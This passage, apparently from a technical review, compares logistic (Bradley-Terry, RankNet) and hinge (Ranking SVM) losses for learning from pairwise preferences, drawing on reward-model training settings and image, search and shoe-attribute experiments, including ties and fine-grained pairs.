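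The rule is not universal, either. *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes that several recent projects had strong results with two or more epochs, and its own experiments include runs of one, two and three. Its two main training collections contain 270,000 comparisons judged by a language model and 80,000 selected from existing datasets. Three epochs on the smaller collection amount to 240,000 comparisons, counting repeats, which is fewer than one epoch on the larger. As with Souri's images, the useful number of epochs probably depends more on the dataset's size and noise than on the loss.

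*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also follows the standard practice, training models of up to 32 billion weights for one epoch.

| Source | Epochs | Learning rate | Other regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tiny Reward Models* | 1 | 0.000015 to 0.000094 | weight decay 0.00001; some layers frozen |
| *RLBFF* | 1 | best of 0.000001, 0.000002 and 0.000003 | |
| *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* | 1 | 0.00001 | two extra terms in the loss |
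| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | 1 | 0.00001 | weight decay 0.001 |

#### Weight decay and the learning rate

Weight decay has almost no effect at these settings. In the usual version of the algorithm, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, that fraction is one in 100 million. Its trial runs used 75,000 comparisons, so even with a separate step for every comparison, the weights would have shrunk by less than 0.1% in total. For *Tiny Reward Models*, the fraction is at most one in 100,000 per step, or 1% over a thousand steps.

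Stronger weight decay might well do harm. It pulls weights towards zero, which makes sense for a model trained from scratch. But a pretrained language model's weights already encode a great deal about text, and shrinking them would erase some of it. The developer wants the model to stay near its starting point, and a small learning rate with a single epoch keeps it there by limiting how far the weights can move.

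The learning rate is therefore a form of regularisation, although its exact value may not be critical. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that training worked over a twentyfold range, from 0.000002 to 0.00004. It then compared 0.000002 with 0.00001 on the 512 validation comparisons and chose between them by logistic loss rather than accuracy. This is reasonable with so few comparisons, because an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the loss takes into account the size of each score difference, which accuracy ignores. However, the loss also penalises overconfidence, so choosing by loss may favour a better-calibrated model over one that orders more pairs correctly.

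#### Centring scores and protecting what the model knows

Only differences between scores affect the loss, so the average score can drift during training. Christiano and colleagues corrected this afterwards by rescaling the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, the fitting algorithm subtracts the average after every round. For a neural network, a developer can add a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum. This need not reduce accuracy, because two scores that sum to zero can still differ by any amount. But the penalty pushes the average of every pair towards zero, even when both answers are excellent or both are terrible. This makes it misleading to compare scores across prompts, though it does no harm when choosing between answers to the same prompt.

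Another kind of regularisation acts on the hidden state, the list of numbers from which the last layer of a language model computes the score. Preference training can distort the hidden state so that it is of little use beyond the training pairs. Training the model to predict text at the same time can prevent this, because the hidden state then has to stay useful for both tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an early example, OpenAI's models for checking answers to school mathematics problems, which learned to label solutions as correct while continuing to predict the next word. Later developers mostly dropped the text prediction. The extra loss terms in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, weighted 0.1 and 0.01, have a related purpose. They encourage scores to develop smoothly and consistently as an answer unfolds.

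Larger models have more capacity, but comparing sizes fairly is difficult because other settings tend to change with size. The same paper used one learning rate for all models, but a batch size of 32 for models of up to 8 billion weights and an effective batch size of 16 for the two largest. The two largest therefore received twice as many updates per epoch. If a 14-billion-weight model were more accurate than an 8-billion-weight one under these settings, the extra capacity, the extra updates or both could explain the difference.

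## The methods compared on the same human data

Few researchers have fitted more than one of the three methods to the same human judgments, and most of those who did changed the features, the network or the length of training along with the loss. They usually compared RankNet with Ranking SVM. Because RankNet and Bradley-Terry have the same loss, the results are also relevant to Bradley-Terry models that compute scores from features.

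### Same features, different method

A program that crops photographs has to choose the best-looking view from many overlapping candidates. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Analysis of Automatic Image Cropping Algorithms*, generated ten pairs of overlapping crops for each of 3,413 photographs and had five online workers judge each pair. They described every crop by 4,096 numbers from a neural network trained to recognise objects. They fitted four ranking methods to about four fifths of the data and chose each method's settings, including C for a linear Ranking SVM, by five-fold cross-validation.

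For the test, each model scored candidate crops in five sizes, at positions on a 5 × 5 grid, for each of 348 other photographs. The researchers compared the highest-scoring crop with one that people had made and approved. Overlap is the area the two crops share divided by the area they cover together, so two crops of equal size that share three quarters of their area have an overlap of 0.6. Edge error is the average distance between matching edges, as a fraction of the photograph's width or height.

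| Method | Scoring function | Overlap | Edge error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking SVM | weighted sum | 0.6019 | 0.1060 |
| RankNet | neural network | 0.6015 | 0.1058 |
| LambdaMART | decision trees | 0.5451 | 0.1217 |
| RankBoost | combination of simple rules | 0.5017 | 0.1383 |

Ranking SVM performed better on overlap and RankNet on edge error, but both differences were negligible. The researchers kept Ranking SVM for their other experiments because RankNet took much longer to train.

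The two methods probably tied because a weighted sum of 4,096 features was already flexible enough for this task. They differ in both loss and scoring function, though, so a better loss in one could instead have offset a better scoring function in the other. LambdaMART fits its trees with a variant of RankNet's loss and did clearly worse than RankNet, which suggests that the scoring function mattered more here than the choice between logistic and hinge loss. But LambdaMART also gives extra weight to pairs that affect the top of the ranking, so this comparison doesn't isolate the scoring function either. Overlap also depends only on the highest-scoring crop, so the two tied models may have ordered the other crops differently.

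The methods do not always perform equally well. The review *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) reports that researchers who ranked speech recordings by emotion eventually found Ranking SVM less effective than RankNet.

#### Web search

Search engine research has produced many more results for the two methods. In *A Cross-Benchmark Comparison of 87 Learning to Rank Methods*, Tax, Bockting and Hiemstra (2015) collected published results on 20 datasets. Each dataset comes with ready-made features for its pages, so differences in features can't explain the results. They scored each method by the share of its available comparisons with other methods that it won, across all datasets and quality measures.

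| Method | Top 3 pages | Top 5 pages | Top 10 pages | MAP | All measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet | 19% (3 datasets) | 29% (3) | 59% (5) | no results | 38% (66 of 173) |
| Ranking SVM | 30% (12 datasets) | 36% (11) | 45% (17) | 34% (13) | 36% (324 of 888) |

Overall, RankNet and Ranking SVM won almost equal shares of their comparisons. RankNet did worse than Ranking SVM on the top three and five pages and better on the top ten, but its results come from so few datasets that the pattern may be due to chance. Two other versions of Ranking SVM won 39% and 41% of their comparisons, so results vary more among versions of Ranking SVM than between Ranking SVM and RankNet.

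These shares also don't account for the strength of the competing methods. RankNet's results come from only three papers, and each compared it with its own selection of methods. A Bradley-Terry model with one score per ranking method would correct for this, since a win over a strong method would count for more than a win over a weak one.

Regularisation produced a much larger difference in the same survey. Linear regression, which predicts each page's grade directly, won 8% of its comparisons. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, won 35%, mostly on the same datasets.

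#### Why search measures differ from pairwise accuracy

In these benchmarks, assessors grade each page's relevance to a query instead of comparing pages, and the ranking methods derive pairs from the grades. The first three measures in the table are versions of NDCG, which usually gives a page of grade g a score of (2ᵍ − 1) / log₂(position + 1), adds up the scores, and divides the total by the highest possible total. MAP is the mean of average precision over all queries, and it only distinguishes relevant pages from irrelevant ones. For each relevant page, average precision takes the share of relevant pages in the ranking down to and including it, then averages these shares.

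Suppose page A has grade 3, B has grade 1, and C and D have grade 0. Five pairs have different grades.

| Order | Pairs in the right order | NDCG | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 4 of 5 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| A, C, B, D | 4 of 5 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| A, C, D, B | 3 of 5 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The order B, A, C, D is perfect by average precision and joint best by pairwise accuracy, but it is by far the worst by NDCG because it puts the best page second. RankNet and Ranking SVM in their basic forms give every pair equal weight, so neither directly optimises NDCG. Similar NDCG results therefore don't show that the two methods have similar pairwise accuracy.

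### Training the features as well

The Place Pulse 2.0 project shows how much the features can matter. In *Deep Learning the City*, Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016) showed volunteers pairs of street photographs from 56 cities and collected 370,134 answers to the question "Which place looks safer?" They ignored ties and randomly split the comparisons into 65% for training, 5% for validation and 30% for testing.

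They started from three networks trained to recognise objects or scenes, and adapted each in two ways. In one version, the network took both photographs together and was trained with a logistic loss to predict the winner. The researchers then fitted a Ranking SVM to the network's features. In the other version, they added a branch that scores each photograph, and trained the whole network jointly on the logistic loss plus λ times a ranking loss. They chose λ by validation accuracy.

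| Network | Ranking SVM, original features | Ranking SVM, adapted features | Network trained with ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.4% | 65.5% | 64.1% |
| PlacesNet | 61.6% | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| VGGNet | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.5% |

Training with the ranking loss gave the best single result, 73.5%. It was more accurate than a Ranking SVM on adapted features for two networks and less accurate for one, with an average gain of only 0.1 points. With roughly 100,000 test comparisons, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the differences for individual networks are probably not accidents of the test set, although they may partly reflect chance variation between training runs. Adapting the features to the street photographs raised the accuracy of Ranking SVM by 7.5 points on average. With older, hand-designed descriptions of colour and texture, Ranking SVM reached only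 56.7%, so its accuracy varied by almost 16 points depending on the features alone.

The best network used both a hinge-type and a logistic loss, so the experiment doesn't compare the two. The network's ranking loss was max(0, −d)², where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. This formula has no margin, although Dubey and colleagues describe it as identical to the loss of Ranking SVM. A pair therefore stops influencing the scores once it is in the right order, and a model that gave every photograph the same score would have a ranking loss of zero.

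#### One score per photograph

Without the Ranking SVM, the networks that took both photographs together were right on 60.3%, 62.2% and 65.3% of pairs. Fitting a Ranking SVM to their features added between 5 and 7 points. Dubey and colleagues attribute the gain to a loss designed explicitly to minimise misordered pairs, but a logistic loss on the winner also penalises those pairs. Unlike the networks alone, the Ranking SVM also gave each photograph a single score, which rules out contradictory predictions such as a cycle.

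Another of their results supports this explanation. They used each network to judge 30 random pairs per photograph, then combined the judgments into one score per photograph with TrueSkill, a rating system for game players. Predicting the winner from those scores raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.5 points, with no change to the loss or the network. At least part of the improvement therefore came from averaging many predictions into a single score.

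#### Capacity and the amount of data

The amount of data also affected which network was best. With 73,806 training comparisons, VGGNet, the deepest network, reached 64.2% and PlacesNet 66.2%. With all 240,587, VGGNet reached 73.5% and PlacesNet 68.8%. A method with less capacity can therefore do better than another on a small dataset but worse on a larger one.

All these accuracies may be somewhat higher than they would be on new photographs. Each photograph appears in six or seven comparisons on average, so after a random split of the comparisons, most test photographs also appear several times in the training data.

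### A hinge loss inside a deep network

*Relative Attribute Classification with Deep Rank SVM* (Ahmed and Yanikoglu, 2020) reports the strongest result in favour of the hinge loss. Ahmed and Yanikoglu started from the same pretrained 16-layer network as Souri and colleagues and similarly augmented the training images with small rotations, flips and crops. They replaced the logistic loss with the squared hinge loss, and added a penalty on the squared weights of the last layer and a term that pulls the scores of tied images together. They set C to 0.1 throughout. They compared their accuracy with RankNet's and DACRL's. DACRL uses the same 16-layer network and outputs a probability for each pair. The DACRL figures below are for its simpler version, which lacks the component that directs attention to parts of the image.

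| Dataset | RankNet | DACRL, simpler version | Deep Rank SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 10 attributes | 82.2% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Photographs of 8 public figures, 11 attributes | 94.4% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Shoes, 10 attributes | 90.3% | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| Shoes, 4 attributes, closely matched pairs | 71.3% | 71.9% | 72.3% |

Deep Rank SVM beats RankNet on every dataset, by as much as 6 points on faces. Ahmed and Yanikoglu attribute this to the loss, which they call the main difference between the systems. But the training schedules also differ a great deal. Ahmed and Yanikoglu trained for 500 epochs on the faces and 200 on the closely matched shoes, while Souri's team trained for 40 and 25. They also used the same learning rate for the old layers as for the new one, which Souri's team did not.

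The RankNet figure for faces matches the one Souri's team published five years earlier, so it apparently comes from the original, shorter training. A RankNet trained for 500 epochs might have closed much of the gap, or it might have overfitted. Without that experiment, we can't attribute the 6-point gap to the hinge loss.

The DACRL results give another reason for doubt. The simpler version gained 3.6 of the 6 points on faces and almost all of the improvement on the public figures, apparently without a hinge loss. It combined information from the two images in a more elaborate way than RankNet, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either. But it shows that a probability-based system could do better than RankNet did with this network.

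The penalty on the last layer also does little to limit how closely a deep network fits its training data, unless something limits the earlier layers too. In an ordinary Ranking SVM, the features are fixed, so shrinking the weights brings the scores closer together. In a deep network, the earlier layers can double every feature while the last layer halves its weights, which leaves the scores unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter.

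On the closely matched shoes, the advantage over RankNet was only 1.0 point. With 4,334 test pairs, an accuracy near 72% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so this advantage could be due to chance. The gains on faces varied by attribute. Accuracy rose from 81.1% to 90.8% for "bald head" but only from 70.3% to 71.2% for "good looking", and it fell from 98.1% to 95.1% for "masculine looking".

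### Changing only the loss

Liu and Okatani (2019), in *Evaluating Artificial Systems for Pairwise Ranking Tasks Sensitive to Individual Differences*, came closest to isolating the effect of the loss function. They asked people to compare pairs of photographed objects on 13 attributes, such as which looked more fragile, glossy or wet. Five workers judged each pair. Each attribute had 1,000 training pairs and 300 test pairs, with no photograph in both sets. They trained the same 19-layer network with four losses, freezing the lower ten layers each time.

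Liu and Okatani score models with a measure called Q instead of pairwise accuracy, because people disagree on many pairs. They estimated how likely a person is to choose each image in a pair, then ranked every possible set of answers to the test from most to least likely. A model's Q is the share of the total probability taken up by sets of answers at least as likely as its own. A low Q means that the model's answers are close to the most typical human ones. They call a model distinguishable from a person when its Q reaches 90%.

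| Loss | Training target | Average Q | Attributes with Q of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | majority choice | 47% | 3 |
| Hinge | majority choice | 40% | 2 |
| Logistic | majority choice | 40% | 3 |
| Logistic | share of votes | 26% | 1 |

The hinge and logistic losses performed about equally well when both used the majority choice. The hinge loss had the lower Q on seven attributes and the logistic loss on five, and both had a Q of 100% on "hard".

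Keeping the logistic loss but replacing the majority choice with the share of votes made a bigger difference, lowering Q on 10 of the 13 attributes. A plausible reason is that majority labels treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. When the two scores are equal, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to their difference has magnitude 0.5 if the target is 1, but only 0.1 if the target is 0.6, the vote share in a 3–2 split. Using vote shares therefore gives less influence to pairs on which people barely agree.

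The hinge loss can't use vote shares in the same way, because a lead in score of 1 minimises it for a single pair, whatever the size of the majority. Weighting the two choices by their votes changes only how much the pair affects the fit. The experiment therefore suggests an indirect advantage for the logistic loss when several people judge each pair.

However, Q is less sensitive to how a loss orders close pairs. Going against a 95% majority makes a set of answers 19 times less likely, while going against a 60% majority makes it only 1.5 times less likely. Two losses could therefore order the closest pairs quite differently and still have similar values of Q.

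### Ties dropped, duplicated or modelled

Ranking SVM has no natural way to handle ties. In *Support vector comparison machines*, Venuto, Hocking and colleagues (2014) tested three approaches to them.

- Drop the ties, fit an ordinary Ranking SVM to the remaining pairs, and then choose a threshold below which a lead counts as a tie.
- Enter each tie twice, once as a win for each item. The two hinge losses add up to 2 for any lead between −1 and 1 and to more outside that range, so duplicated ties only discourage large leads.
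- Model the ties directly with a method called SVMcompare. It tries to keep the leads in tied pairs below 1 and those in other pairs above 1, with as wide a gap as possible. With a gap of 0.4 on each side, for example, tied items differ by at most 0.6 and winners lead by at least 1.4.

Each model had to predict whether the first item won, the second item won or the two tied. The researchers tested C and the width of a Gaussian kernel on a 10 × 10 grid and kept the combination that performed best on a separate validation set.

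In simulations where half the pairs were ties, dropping the ties gave the highest error, duplicating them gave a lower one, and SVMcompare gave the lowest. With 400 training pairs, all three approaches performed about equally when 10% were ties. When 90% were ties, dropping them left only 40 pairs to learn from, and the two approaches that used the ties were clearly better on two of the three simulated scoring functions.

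The human data came from 5,000 people who had each rated ten kinds of sushi on a five-point scale. Venuto and colleagues turned each person's ratings into five pairs, and 71% of the 25,000 pairs were ties. These ties are less informative than direct judgments of equality, because someone may slightly prefer one of two kinds of sushi they rated the same. The features described both the sushi and the person. In a linear model the person's features would cancel out, since they are the same on both sides of a pair, but with the Gaussian kernel the model can learn different preferences for people of different ages or regions.

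SVMcompare again had the lowest error, but the three approaches had about the same AUC, which here summarises performance over all thresholds for declaring a tie. Modelling the ties therefore probably improved the threshold more than the scores. A better threshold matters for a program that has to declare ties. For a reward model that only has to order answers, the result agrees with Burges and with Yu and Grauman, who earlier found that including ties made little difference to accuracy.

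The researchers also compared SVMcompare with Elo, the chess rating system, which updates one score per player after each game and is closely related to Bradley-Terry. SVMcompare predicted results better than Elo when it had 16 features for each player, including the Elo rating and past results. It did worse when its only features were Elo and a similar rating. The advantage over Elo therefore seems to have come at least partly from the additional information, so it isn't evidence against the logistic model behind Elo.

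Ties raise the same issue for the logistic loss. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains reward models for generated video, reports that a plain Bradley-Terry model often gives tied videos quite different scores. A version with a separate probability for ties gives them similar scores and still scores clear winners much higher than the videos they beat.

### Comparisons against ratings

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same small network, trained with different labels and different losses. The network used features from a pretrained model of images and text. The data were 15,646 images with captions, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for how well the caption fitted the image. One version learned to predict the average ratings with a squared-error loss, and the other learned from an equal number of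 pairs with the hinge loss. The researchers derived the preference in each pair from the average ratings, rather than asking people to compare the pairs directly.

| Training | Agreement with the ratings' order (Kendall's tau) | Accuracy on captions of the same image |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, ratings | 0.758 | not reported |
| Ratings, squared error | 0.811 | 85.7% |
| Comparisons, hinge loss | 0.800 | 84.6% |
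| Comparisons of captions for the same image, hinge loss | not reported | 84.8% |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.800 corresponds to an accuracy of 90% and 0.811 to about 90.5%. Ratings were therefore slightly better, as expected when the comparisons contain only part of the information in the ratings. People who compare captions directly might give less noisy labels than people who rate them, but this design can't detect that benefit.

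Tuning had a larger effect than the choice between ratings and comparisons. The earlier system had the same architecture as the new ratings model but used a dropout rate of 80% and a learning rate of 0.00001. Minni and colleagues lowered dropout to 20%, raised the initial learning rate to 0.001 and stopped training when the validation loss no longer improved. These changes raised tau by 0.053, about five times the difference between training on ratings and training on comparisons.

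The last row of the table is relevant to fine-grained pairs, because captions of the same image tend to have similar ratings. In a small study with eight people, ratings differed by an average of 1.16 points for captions of the same image and 2.57 for captions of different images. Training on 5,066 same-image pairs gave about the same accuracy on same-image test pairs as training on 9,988 random pairs. Each close pair therefore seems to have been at least as useful as a random one for this task, though the close pairs had the advantage of resembling the test pairs. Performance peaked with 60% of the original number of random pairs, and using five times the original number brought no improvement.

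*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that reward models for language model answers performed much better when trained on ratings than with Bradley-Terry, although the Bradley-Terry data left out answers that annotators could not tell apart.

### What it would take to isolate the loss

Of these experiments, only the one by Liu and Okatani changed the loss and nothing else, and even that comparison may not be fair. When two scores are equal, the hinge loss has twice the gradient of the logistic loss, so at the same learning rate plain gradient descent starts training with steps twice as large. The best number of epochs and the best penalty may differ too. A fair test would keep the data, features and network the same but tune these settings separately for each loss, with the same number of attempts.

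It would also need enough test pairs. If two models make different predictions on 10% of pairs, detecting a 1-point difference in accuracy takes about 4,000 test pairs, even when both models are tested on the same ones. With 300 pairs, as for each of Liu and Okatani's attributes, the difference would have to be nearly 4 points to be detected. The experiments make it unlikely that either loss has a large advantage on every kind of data, but they don't rule out an advantage of a point or two. The difference could also be larger on fine-grained pairs and disappear in an average dominated by coarse ones.

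## Coarse and fine-grained pairs in image experiments

Researchers have tested both Ranking SVM and RankNet on coarse and fine-grained pairs of UT-Zap50K shoe images, so the two methods can be compared on each kind of pair separately.

### The shoe pairs

The collection contains 50,025 catalogue photographs of shoes, all in the same orientation on a white background. Yu and Grauman chose four attributes on which shoes can differ slightly: "open", "pointy", "sporty" and "comfort". They sampled 3,000 pairs for each, mostly two shoes of the same type made for the same gender. Five workers judged each pair, answering "more", "less" or "equal" and rating their confidence as high, medium or low.

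The first panel judged about 40% of the pairs "equal". These 4,612 pairs went to a second panel without that option and became the fine-grained set. The coarse set contains the pairs that the first panel ordered. "Coarse" therefore describes the difference in the attribute, not in overall appearance, so two similar running shoes form a coarse pair if workers readily saw that one was sportier.

For the coarse test, Yu and Grauman held out 300 pairs per attribute and averaged over ten random splits. For the fine-grained test, they trained on the coarse pairs and tested on all 4,612 fine-grained ones. Souri and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure but used only the fine-grained pairs left after filtering, roughly 4,300. The table gives the mean accuracy over the four attributes.

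| Method | Features | Coarse | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking SVM | hand-made | 89.57% | 61.62% |
| Local rankers | hand-made | 91.64% | 66.43% |
| Ranking SVM | VGG-16, frozen | 90.75% | 65.91% |
| RankNet | VGG-16, fine-tuned | 95.67% | 71.26% |

The hand-made features describe each image's colours and the layout of its edges and textures. VGG-16 is the 16-layer image network that Souri's team adapted. Every method's accuracy is between 24 and 28 points lower on the fine-grained pairs than on the coarse pairs, a much larger gap than the differences between methods on either set.

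### How much RankNet gained

On coarse pairs, RankNet had an error rate of 4.33%, less than half that of the Ranking SVM with VGG-16 features (9.25%). On fine-grained pairs, the rates were 28.74% and 34.09%, so RankNet's was only about a sixth lower. In percentage points, however, RankNet's advantage was slightly larger on fine-grained pairs (5.4) than on coarse ones (4.9).

Which comparison is fairer depends on how many of the errors were avoidable. Noisy judgments limit accuracy most when two items are close. If even a perfect model could reach only 76% on the fine-grained pairs, RankNet would have removed the same share of the avoidable errors in both sets, but if a perfect model could reach 100%, RankNet's advantage shrank.

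RankNet differed from the Ranking SVM both in its loss and in adjusting its features to each attribute. The result for coarse pairs depends heavily on which frozen features the Ranking SVM uses. Singh and Lee (2016), in *End-to-End Localization and Ranking for Relative Attributes*, report 94.69% accuracy for a Ranking SVM that used features from an earlier layer of a different network, AlexNet. RankNet's error is less than a fifth lower than that SVM's. The earlier layer probably keeps more information about where things are in the picture, which helps when every shoe faces the same way. Singh and Lee did not test on the fine-grained pairs, so it is unknown whether a similar choice of features would have narrowed the gap there.

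Singh and Lee also tested models trained on the coarse pairs on another shoe collection, with less uniform photographs. The accuracy of the Ranking SVM with AlexNet features fell to 73.7%. Their network, which uses RankNet's loss and learns to crop each photograph to the relevant part, reached 88.5%. On the original coarse pairs, the two had been only 1.1 points apart. Learned features seem to matter more when the position and style of the items vary, although this test had only 140 pairs for each of three attributes.

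Later work has barely raised accuracy on the fine-grained shoes. The best result in the comparison by Ahmed and Yanikoglu is 72.44%, from the full version of DACRL, just ahead of their Deep Rank SVM. Both results are about one percentage point above RankNet's from 2015, despite changes to the loss, the length of training and the way the network combines the two images.

### Are the labels too noisy?

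At least four of the five workers confidently agreed on 63% of fine-grained pairs and 66% of coarse ones. This seems to be evidence against the idea that the plateau occurs because many of the fine-grained labels are close to arbitrary.

But the two panels had different numbers of options. If workers answered at random, at least four of five would agree 37.5% of the time with two options, but only 13.6% of the time with three. The 63% agreement on the second panel is therefore weaker evidence of a visible difference than the 66% on the first.

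The 63% is also compatible with very different amounts of noise. Leaving confidence aside, if every pair were equally hard, each worker would pick the better shoe about 74% of the time, and the majority of five would be right for 89% of pairs. If instead 41% of pairs were obvious and workers guessed on the rest, agreement would still be 63%, but no model could be expected to match more than 70% of the labels, and RankNet would already be at that limit. The 89% and 70% limits are probably both too low, because the 63% leaves out pairs on which four workers agreed with less confidence.

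Yu and Grauman later treated part of their fine-grained set as having no visible difference. For *Just Noticeable Differences in Visual Attributes* (2015), they needed examples of shoes that people cannot tell apart, so they used the fine-grained pairs on which only three or four workers had agreed, with medium confidence. This gave about 350 pairs per attribute, roughly a third of the set.

If the labels of those pairs were pure chance, the best possible accuracy on the whole set would be about 84%. RankNet, at 71% overall, would then have been right on about 81% of the remaining pairs, still 14 points below its accuracy on coarse pairs. The true effect of noise is probably smaller, because a four-to-one vote usually contains some information. Noise could therefore explain a substantial part of the 24-point drop, but probably not all of it.

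### Training only on coarse pairs

Every model in the first table learned only from coarse pairs. Such a model may learn that trainers are sportier than high heels without learning what makes one trainer sportier than another.

Yu and Grauman (2016), in *Semantic Jitter*, tried to fill this gap with artificial images. They used a generator that draws a shoe from a list of attribute strengths. They created 1,000 imaginary shoes, then raised or lowered one attribute of each and kept everything else constant. They paired versions of the same shoe and versions of different shoes, and added these pairs to the real training data. The generator could draw only small images, so they retrained the earlier methods on real photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The table averages the three attributes they tested.

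| Method | Coarse | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking SVM | 89.7% | 62.9% |
| Local rankers | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Singh and Lee's network | 93.7% | 68.1% |
| The same network with artificial pairs added | 95.4% | 69.5% |

The artificial pairs raised accuracy by 1.8 points on coarse pairs and 1.4 on fine-grained ones. If a lack of close training pairs were the main cause of the drop, the gain would probably be larger on the fine-grained set. The test is weak, though, because the labels came from the generator's settings and agreed with human judgments only 78% of the time. The generator also changed the attribute by two standard deviations, so many pairs may have looked alike overall without being close in the quality judged.

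A second test used photographs of the same person smiling to different degrees. Adding artificial faces raised the accuracy of the local rankers from 69.3% to 75.0% and that of the network from 81.5% to 84.4%. These gains are larger, but the test had only 211 pairs, so they amount to 12 and 6 more correct answers.

Yu and Grauman also collected new human comparisons on ten attributes. They found the attribute words by asking people to complete the sentence "Shoe A is a little more … than Shoe B". The local rankers averaged 85.5% and the network 87.2% when trained and tested on these comparisons. Most of the pairs were evidently easier than the fine-grained ones from 2014, even though the attribute words came from people describing subtle differences.

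On this dataset, how much each method gained from the artificial pairs depended on its capacity. Adding automatically labelled pairs raised the network's average by 1.6 points but the local rankers' by only 0.3. When artificial pairs with human-checked labels replaced half of the real ones, the network gained 0.5 points and the local rankers 0.8. Apparently, a flexible network can use many extra pairs even when over a fifth of the labels are wrong, while a small local model benefits more from correctly labelled ones.

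Yu and Grauman (2019), in *Thinking Outside the Pool*, trained a generator to produce pairs that would confuse the current model. People labelled the new pairs before the model learned from them. This again improved accuracy on fine-grained comparisons.

### A separate ranker for each comparison

Yu and Grauman's original explanation was that a single scoring function cannot capture every relevant detail. A global Ranking SVM placed trainers and high heels at opposite ends of the scale for "formal", but Yu and Grauman could see no clear pattern in how it ordered similar heels. Their local ranker therefore fits a new model for every test pair.

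1. Learn a distance between images for the attribute in question. The fit makes images that workers called "equal" close together and images that workers put in order far apart, so details irrelevant to the attribute count for less.
2. Compare the test pair with every training pair. Match each test image with one training image, multiply the two distances, then do the same with the training images swapped and keep the smaller product.
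3. Select the 100 training pairs with the smallest products.
4. Fit a linear Ranking SVM to those 100 pairs, and use it to order the two test images.

Suppose the two distances are 0.2 and 0.5 when the images are matched one way, and 0.9 and 0.8 when they are matched the other way. The products are 0.10 and 0.72, so the distance between the pairs is 0.10, the smaller of the two. Multiplying has a drawback that Yu and Grauman do not discuss. If a training pair contains an image almost identical to one of the test images, the product is close to zero even if the other two images are very different.

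They also tested simpler versions to see which steps mattered.

| Training pairs used | Coarse | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs (global ranker) | 89.6% | 61.6% |
| 100 random pairs | 84.3% | 58.0% |
| 100 nearest pairs, ordinary distance | 90.1% | 63.0% |
| 100 nearest pairs, learned distance | 91.6% | 66.4% |

Using only 100 pairs lowers accuracy unless they are well chosen. With an ordinary distance, the local ranker was only slightly better than the global one. The learned distance added another 3.4 points on fine-grained pairs, more than choosing nearby pairs had gained on its own.

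The average hides large differences between attributes.

| Attribute, fine-grained pairs | Global Ranking SVM | Local rankers | RankNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 60.2% | 74.9% | 73.5% |
| Pointy | 59.6% | 63.7% | 68.2% |
| Sporty | 62.7% | 64.5% | 73.1% |
| Comfort | 64.0% | 62.5% | 70.3% |

About three quarters of the local rankers' average gain came from "open", where the relevant detail is always at the top of the shoe. The local rankers did slightly better than RankNet on that attribute, despite using hand-made features. On "comfort" they did 1.5 points worse than the global ranker, although they had done 2.4 points better on coarse pairs. Yu and Grauman suggest that the subtle signs of comfort appear in different places in different pairs. The loss could also be chance, as there were only about 1,100 test pairs per attribute.

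Like the global Ranking SVM, RankNet gives each image a single score, yet it was almost 5 points more accurate on average than the local rankers. Much of the global Ranking SVM's difficulty therefore seems to have come from its features and linear form rather than from its use of a single scoring function. Yu and Grauman had warned that a more flexible global model could be confidently wrong where training data are sparse, but the more flexible model did better on these shoe images.

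Local rankers also have practical disadvantages. Each prediction took about three seconds with 20,000 training pairs, and its model can't be reused for other pairs. The predictions can also be circular, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, because the items have no common score. A developer who needs a reward for each item would first have to combine many local predictions into a ranking.

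### Differences too small to see

A model with one score per item will almost always put one item ahead, even when people see no difference. In *Just Noticeable Differences*, Yu and Grauman argue that no single threshold on the difference in scores can identify the pairs that look equal, because the difference people can notice varies from one kind of image to another. Human colour vision is similar in that the smallest change people can detect depends on the colour they start from.

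Their alternative begins with a Ranking SVM trained on both ordered and equal pairs. For a new pair, the method computes the gap between the two scores and estimates how common that gap is among the ordered training pairs and among the equal ones. It then finds the most similar training pairs and counts how many of them were ordered. It multiplies these two pieces of evidence to make its prediction.

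For example, suppose the gap is twice as common among equal pairs as among ordered ones. If 80% of the similar training pairs were ordered, the method compares 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for a visible difference with 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for a tie, and predicts that people will see a difference. For other images with the same gap, where only 40% of the similar pairs were ordered, it compares 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 with 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and predicts a tie.

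Yu and Grauman measured success with AUC and F1. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the target pairs and produces few false positives.

| Method | Shoes, F1 | Shoes, AUC | Faces, F1 | Faces, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the gap in score | 60.1 | 0.761 | 63.5 | 0.611 |
| Logistic regression on the gap | 45.6 | 0.773 | 63.0 | 0.705 |
| Local method | 63.8 | 0.815 | 74.0 | 0.791 |

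The local method was clearly better on faces, but its lead in F1 on shoes was small compared with the variation between runs. On "comfort" it did worse than a simple threshold. Yu and Grauman suspect noisy labels, because comfort is perhaps the most subjective of the four attributes.

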